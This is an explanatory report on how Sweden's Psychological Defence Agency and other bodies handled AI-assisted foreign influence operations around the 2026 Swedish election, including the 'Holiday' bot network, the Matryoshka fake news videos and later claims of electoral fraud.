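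Two analysts from the Psychological Defence Agency worked at the EU's diplomatic service in Brussels during 2025, one in the strategic communication unit and the other in the task force for Eastern Europe. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, paid for both posts. A third expert from the Psychological Defence Agency joined the EU's first rapid response mission against hybrid threats, which spent a month in Moldova before the parliamentary election. The agency had already translated its handbooks and card game into Romanian for Moldovan officials, and it gave election training in both Moldova and Romania at their request. It believes this experience improved its preparations for 2026, which is plausible, since Swedish analysts could see Russian methods there that they had not met at home.

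In February 2026 the Psychological Defence Agency's *Remissvar SOU 2025:101* (2026) supported a government inquiry's proposals for how Sweden should supervise compliance with the AI Act. Its main point concerned Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, including manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. The agency wrote that hostile actors use such methods against Sweden, so the authorities that enforce the ban must also be able to deal with foreign influence campaigns that fall under it. It also welcomed the Act's rules on labelling deepfakes and some AI-generated text.

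The agency acknowledged that this approach is limited, because foreign states often direct their campaigns from outside the EU, where the Act has little direct force. A Swedish supervisor can act against a company that sells a banned system in Sweden, but it can do very little about an operator in St Petersburg who runs a model on a private server. Such an operator will not label deepfakes either. The agency therefore asked for other measures alongside the law and for close cooperation with the supervisors. One of the supervisors would be the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, which the inquiry wanted to oversee AI systems intended to influence elections or voters.

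### The national strategy of July 2026

The government adopted its first national strategy for psychological defence less than seven weeks before the election, too late to change the preparations much. The strategy's six goals describe where Sweden should be by 2030. The goals are based on four areas of work: countering malign information influence, maintaining the population's will to defend the country, keeping the media and public information running in a crisis, and international cooperation.

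The strategy describes AI as both a threat and a tool. By 2030 the agency should be continually developing AI-based methods for collecting and analysing open information, with the intelligence services adding what they know. The agency began this work in 2025 with technical help from the research institute RISE. The government also wants better evidence of who is behind a campaign, because Sweden cannot freeze the assets of those responsible unless it can identify them.

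Four authorities received assignments along with the strategy. The Psychological Defence Agency must work more closely with the Armed Forces, the Security Service and the Civil Defence and Resilience Agency, paying particular attention to the growing use of AI. It must also work with the National Cybersecurity Centre to find links between cyberattacks and information influence. Russia had combined the two in Moldova the year before.

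## The "Holiday" bot network and the election of September 2026

The most detailed public account of AI-driven activity against Sweden before the 2026 election concerns a network of about 1,200 X accounts, which the Psychological Defence Agency provisionally named "Holiday". In its report of 31 August, the agency (MPF, 2026) described the network as partly AI-driven and counted more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares. That is an average of only about 40 per account. The totals include activity against several other countries, so the Swedish share was smaller.

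The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, found the first accounts after holding an agency-led exercise on detecting and handling influence attempts. The agency's analysts later established that the accounts belonged to a larger network that was still growing. The discovery is probably the most concrete result reported from the agency's training, though the bank might have noticed the accounts anyway.

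### How the network behaved

The accounts aimed at Sweden were all more than ten years old, and old accounts tend to look more trustworthy than new ones. In spring 2025 their operators changed the usernames and deleted traces of earlier activity. Manipulated location data made the accounts appear to connect from Sweden. Their generic AI-generated profile pictures and low follower counts were less convincing.

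That spring, when the government or an opposition party made a proposal, some of the network's accounts praised it warmly and others attacked it. Each account kept a consistent character, either for or against the government, with an interest in particular issues such as immigration or the climate. The accounts also chatted about matches in Allsvenskan, the top Swedish football league, and about looking forward to their holidays. The agency thinks this was probably meant to make them seem more human.

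The network went quiet towards the end of 2025. The agency suggests that the pause may have been a planned stage in the network's development, that the customer may have changed its instructions, or that the operators may have wanted to avoid detection. When the network returned some months later, it had grown to its full size and was active around the clock. The accounts now used humour and sarcasm, picked topics that were trending among Swedish users and replied directly to real people, including some with large followings. They also joined pile-ons against politicians, public authorities, companies and media outlets. Their posts drew more views and likes than before, and real Swedish users replied to them.

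These improvements weaken some of the advice in the same report. The agency tells the public to look out for obviously AI-generated profile pictures, signs of machine translation and usernames with random letters and numbers. Looking for signs of machine translation would have been less useful against the second version of Holiday. The agency advises organisations to learn how many followers, comments and mentions are normal for their channels, and to look into any sudden jump that nothing else explains. This advice may stay useful for longer because it depends on numbers rather than style.

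### What the network achieved

The agency illustrates the network's "polarising effect" with a map of posts from one day in spring 2026, coloured red, yellow or green by tone. The map shows that the accounts posted both hostile and enthusiastic messages, but it cannot show whether these made readers more hostile or more enthusiastic. The agency reports no measurement of opinion, and a real user's reply may only mean that the user disagreed.

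The report does not establish that the buyer wanted to sway the election either. The network started more than a year before the vote and followed the day's news. It also supported both sides, which a buyer who wanted one side to win would hardly have paid for. This pattern fits an attempt to make Swedish debate angrier. That could still matter in an election year, but X had closed the accounts by the end of August.

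### Disinformation as a service

Holiday was a commercial product. According to the agency, online propaganda in the 2010s relied heavily on troll farms, where people wrote posts by hand, and states gradually handed much of the work to private firms with state ties. From about 2019, more and more companies offered influence operations, along with paid influencers and fake networks. With generative AI, one computer is now enough to run a campaign.

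The company that the agency believes supplied Holiday advertises on Telegram, where it takes orders from customers worldwide. It sells ready-made sets of hundreds or thousands of fake accounts and will also run them for the customer. Its other services include hacking, smear campaigns and doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details to frighten them. It charges more for larger and more sophisticated networks, and for TikTok accounts that are several years old, have a verified identity and have many followers.

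Simple fake engagement is very cheap. As a test, NATO StratCom COE, a Riga-based research centre for strategic communication, bought it for advertisements on five platforms and got 206,234 views, 17,442 comments and 200 likes for €252. Even counting the full price against the comments alone, each cost less than 1.5 cents. A network that argues in fluent Swedish for months presumably costs much more. The centre also found that X removed a larger share of fake accounts and engagement than most platforms, while Instagram and TikTok left most of the engagement in place.

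### Who bought it

The agency reports clear indications that a supplier in East Asia created the network. It also has evidence that a state ordered the network and is behind it, but it names neither the state nor the supplier. It adds that the network has not been definitively tied to a particular operator through technical traces such as servers or login data. The agency has not published the evidence behind its assessment.

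The supplier's location is weak evidence of where its customer is based. Some Holiday accounts had earlier taken part in campaigns aimed at the United States, China and Taiwan, under other names and in other languages. The agency thinks the same company probably sold those campaigns to other customers. A state can more easily deny involvement if it hires such a company, and the agency says several states regularly do so.

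Some news coverage blamed Russia, including a Greek article by Καϊσερλίδης (2026), *Η Σουηδία προειδοποιεί* ("Sweden warns"), whose headline called the 1,200 bots a Russian "campaign". This attribution may prove correct, but the agency's report does not support it.

### How X came to close the accounts

The agency cannot give platforms orders, so it worked with the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS), Sweden's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, to alert X to the network. X concluded that the accounts broke its own rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour and closed all of them in summer 2026.

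The DSA requires large platforms to reduce systemic risks, which can include coordinated disinformation campaigns. That gave X a reason to act, but the agency describes a warning followed by a decision under X's own rules, and mentions no legal order. This route had the practical advantage that nobody had to prove which state had paid for the accounts, or that any particular post was false.

Researchers outside government had more trouble with X that August, when they tried to get a set of fake news videos removed.

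### Fake news videos about Swedish politicians

On 18 August, a Russian operation known as Matryoshka published at least six fake news videos on X. Nazari and Smirnova traced the campaign in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, written for Alliance4Europe and CeMAS, two organisations that monitor disinformation. The videos imitated Dagens Nyheter, Der Spiegel, Euronews and other outlets. They attacked two governing parties, the Moderates and the Christian Democrats, as well as Ukraine and Ukrainian refugees, and tried to spread fear about the election. Another video published two days later claimed that Russian election interference was a myth spread by ruling parties.

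The investigative outlet The Insider called this Matryoshka's first known campaign against Sweden. The videos falsely linked politicians to paedophiles and financial criminals. One claimed that German hackers had broken into BankID, Sweden's electronic identification system, to influence the election. In *Russiske aktører blander sig i svensk valg med falske historier om statsministeren*, the Danish fact-checker Engelbrecht (2026) also found false stories from Russian sources on X and TikTok about Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and his deputy, Ebba Busch.

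The Insider's *The Kremlin’s Matryoshka bot network brings Sweden’s prime minister* covered a second wave, which came at the end of August and combined stories about Kristersson with stories about the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal. Fake front pages of the newspapers Expressen and Svenska Dagbladet mocked the two men together, and one page put their faces on cartoon characters' bodies.

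These are the best-documented fakes of Swedish politicians from the campaign, but it is unclear whether AI played much part in making them. Nazari and Smirnova describe stock footage with overlaid text and ominous music, which requires only ordinary editing software. Neither they nor The Insider reports that the makers used AI. Neither account mentions a convincing deepfake of a party leader, which the agency's warnings had made easy to imagine.

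It is also unclear exactly who made them. The Insider links Matryoshka to the Kremlin. Nazari and Smirnova attribute it to Russian state or state-aligned actors, but say the individual operators remain unknown.

The posts about the Swedish election had between 133,000 and 211,000 views each. The NATO centre had bought about as many views, along with thousands of comments, for €252. Nazari and Smirnova think fake accounts produced a substantial share of the views, and they found only limited interest from real users. The operators also tag newsrooms and send their videos to fact-checkers, including Engelbrecht's colleagues at TjekDet, much as the operators of Overload did in 2024. The two researchers therefore advised Swedish organisations not to spend time checking each video.

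On 22 August, the researchers reported the videos to X as illegal impersonation, using the reporting tool that the DSA requires. X refused to remove them the next day, saying that Swedish law on scams and fraud did not require it. It took the videos down on 24 August, six days after they first appeared and after the operation had peaked. The researchers had also alerted PTS and the European Commission, so it is hard to know why X reversed its decision. Their complaint concerned whether individual posts broke the law. In the Holiday case, X had looked at how an entire network behaved, which is probably the better approach to an operation that can replace a deleted video within hours.

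Markus Wiechel, a Sweden Democrat member of the Riksdag, asked Carl-Oskar Bohlin, the minister for civil defence, about Matryoshka in a written question titled *Rysk påverkansoperation* (Russian influence operation). In his reply, published by the defence ministry (Försvarsdepartementet), Bohlin agreed that such operations were a serious threat and pointed to the new national strategy.

### The statement of 14 September

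In a poll that the agency published shortly before the election, 64 per cent of Swedish adults thought it very or quite likely that foreign actors would try to influence the country during the year, according to Euronews' *Sweden is preparing for AI-powered election interference* (2026). The figure covers attempts to influence Sweden in general, so it does not show how many people expected interference in the election.

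The day after the vote, the agency and the National Cybersecurity Centre issued a joint statement. Digi.no's *Ingen store angrep mot valget i Sverige* (No major attacks on the election in Sweden) quotes Karin Lönnheden, the agency's head of operations, who reported no "extensive coordinated activity from actors that we follow" in connection with the conduct of the election. John Billow, head of the cybersecurity centre, had noted no cyber incidents that affected it.

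Lönnheden's wording does not rule out smaller operations, or activity by actors the agency does not follow. "The conduct of the election" may also mean the voting and counting rather than the campaign before them. Some headlines went much further. *Svenske myndigheder* (2026), in the Danish tabloid B.T., reported in its headline that there was no sign of foreign influence on the election, though the article quoted the same sentence from Lönnheden. *Myndighet* (2026), a text from the Swedish news agency TT published in Ålandstidningen, was narrower and reported no major cyberattacks or coordinated foreign influence campaigns.

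Even TT's version is hard to reconcile with Matryoshka, which was both foreign and coordinated. Lönnheden's own sentence fits better if the agency considered the operation too small to count as extensive. That view would be consistent with the agency's judgement before the election that Sweden was not a priority target for Russia, and Nazari and Smirnova's finding that the operation had little real reach would support it.

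### Claims of electoral fraud

Rumours of fraud had started before polling day. On 4 September the Election Authority reported a technical error that might have affected about 4,000 advance votes. Nilsson (2026) reported in *Rumours of voter fraud spread after voting problems in Sweden* that someone on X soon wrote of "voter fraud everywhere", a claim the authority rejected. Two days before the vote, Nilsson (2026) examined the claims on social media in a longer fact-check, *Experts on “voter fraud” in Sweden*. The experts saw no sign that anyone had acted deliberately.

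The subject became much bigger on 21 September, when news broke of a criminal investigation in Borlänge, a town in the county of Dalarna. A Left Party candidate had won a seat in the Riksdag with the help of 648 personal votes, which voters cast by ticking a candidate's name. Ruderstam (2026), in *FOI*, summarised allegations from an anonymous complaint and media reports that someone had driven voters to polling stations and given them money and ready-marked ballot papers. Buying a vote is a crime, but not all of the other alleged acts are. The candidate denied the accusations, and as of 24 September the authorities had not notified anyone that they were a suspect.

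Many people appealed to the Election Review Board (Valprövningsnämnden). If the board found that cheating had affected the result, it could order a new vote for the more than 200,000 eligible voters in Dalarna. Police and prosecutors were also looking into suspected fraud in other places, including Järva, Landskrona and Luleå.

Analysts at FOI, the defence research agency, thought it very likely that actors linked to Russia were helping to spread the posts about fraud. One of them, Johannes Lindgren, knew that several Russia-linked networks had targeted the election and would have been extremely surprised if they had stayed out of this debate. His reasoning is sensible, but he inferred their involvement from what they had done before. FOI acknowledged that it was difficult to know who was behind all the anonymous accounts commenting on the subject. According to Gustafsson (2026), in *Experten*,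 AI is part of the difficulty. In the same article, the security expert Hanna Linderstål suggested that the long-term effect could amount to "cognitive warfare", in which someone manipulates what people think of the whole system.

Swedish news media did much to spread the subject of electoral fraud without foreign help. Ola Svenonius, a research leader at FOI, told Flamman in *Kraftigt ökad rapportering om valfusk* (Sharp increase in reporting on electoral fraud) that Swedish outlets had published almost ten times as many items about fraud as in 2022. Coverage in 2022 peaked around election week and then faded. In 2026 it was low around the vote, then jumped to more than 2,000 items two weeks later. Svenonius noted that no equally clear suspicion had emerged in 2022, and that the right, where many of the accusations originated, had won that year.

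The new duty to report incidents also made problems more visible. By 20 October the Election Authority had received 5,200 reports. About half concerned ballot papers, and about 7 per cent improper influence, such as a relative trying to affect someone's vote. The political scientist Emma Ricknell welcomed the openness but warned that people might mistake easier access to reports for a sudden rise in incidents. One of the largest campaign sites urging people to appeal made the reports searchable and mixed them with testimony from the public. A pseudonymous X account that the magazine Expo has described as pro-Russian runs the site.

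That description is not enough to place the case within the Psychological Defence Agency's mandate, because a Swede with pro-Russian views is not a foreign actor and so falls outside it. The agency could investigate whether foreign accounts were amplifying the claims, and warn the public if they were. The police and prosecutors were responsible for determining whether anyone had bought votes in Borlänge, and the Election Review Board for determining whether that had changed the result. The joint statement of 14 September could not answer any of these questions, since it came a week before the Borlänge news.

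Foreign amplification would not have shown that the suspicions were false, either. If the agency had described the debate as a Russian campaign, many people with legitimate questions about the investigation would have had good reason to feel insulted.

### Reviews and new assignments

The government's instructions for the National Cybersecurity Centre's election work, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt* (Regeringskansliet), required the centre to deliver a written final report to the Ministry of Defence by 1 December 2026. The Psychological Defence Agency does not appear to have published an evaluation of its own election work.

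On 6 November the Government Offices published two assignments for the agency. The first, Regeringskansliet's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar* (2026), is to take measures that help carry out the national strategy. The second, Regeringskansliet's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, Myndigheten för civilt försvar, Försvarsmakten* (2026), is to draw up proposals to strengthen Swedes' will to defend their country, together with the Armed Forces, the Civil Defence and Resilience Agency and the Defence Conscription and Assessment Agency (Totalförsvarets plikt- och prövningsverk).

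The government issued both assignments with the strategy on 28 July, although the date of publication makes them look like a response to the election.
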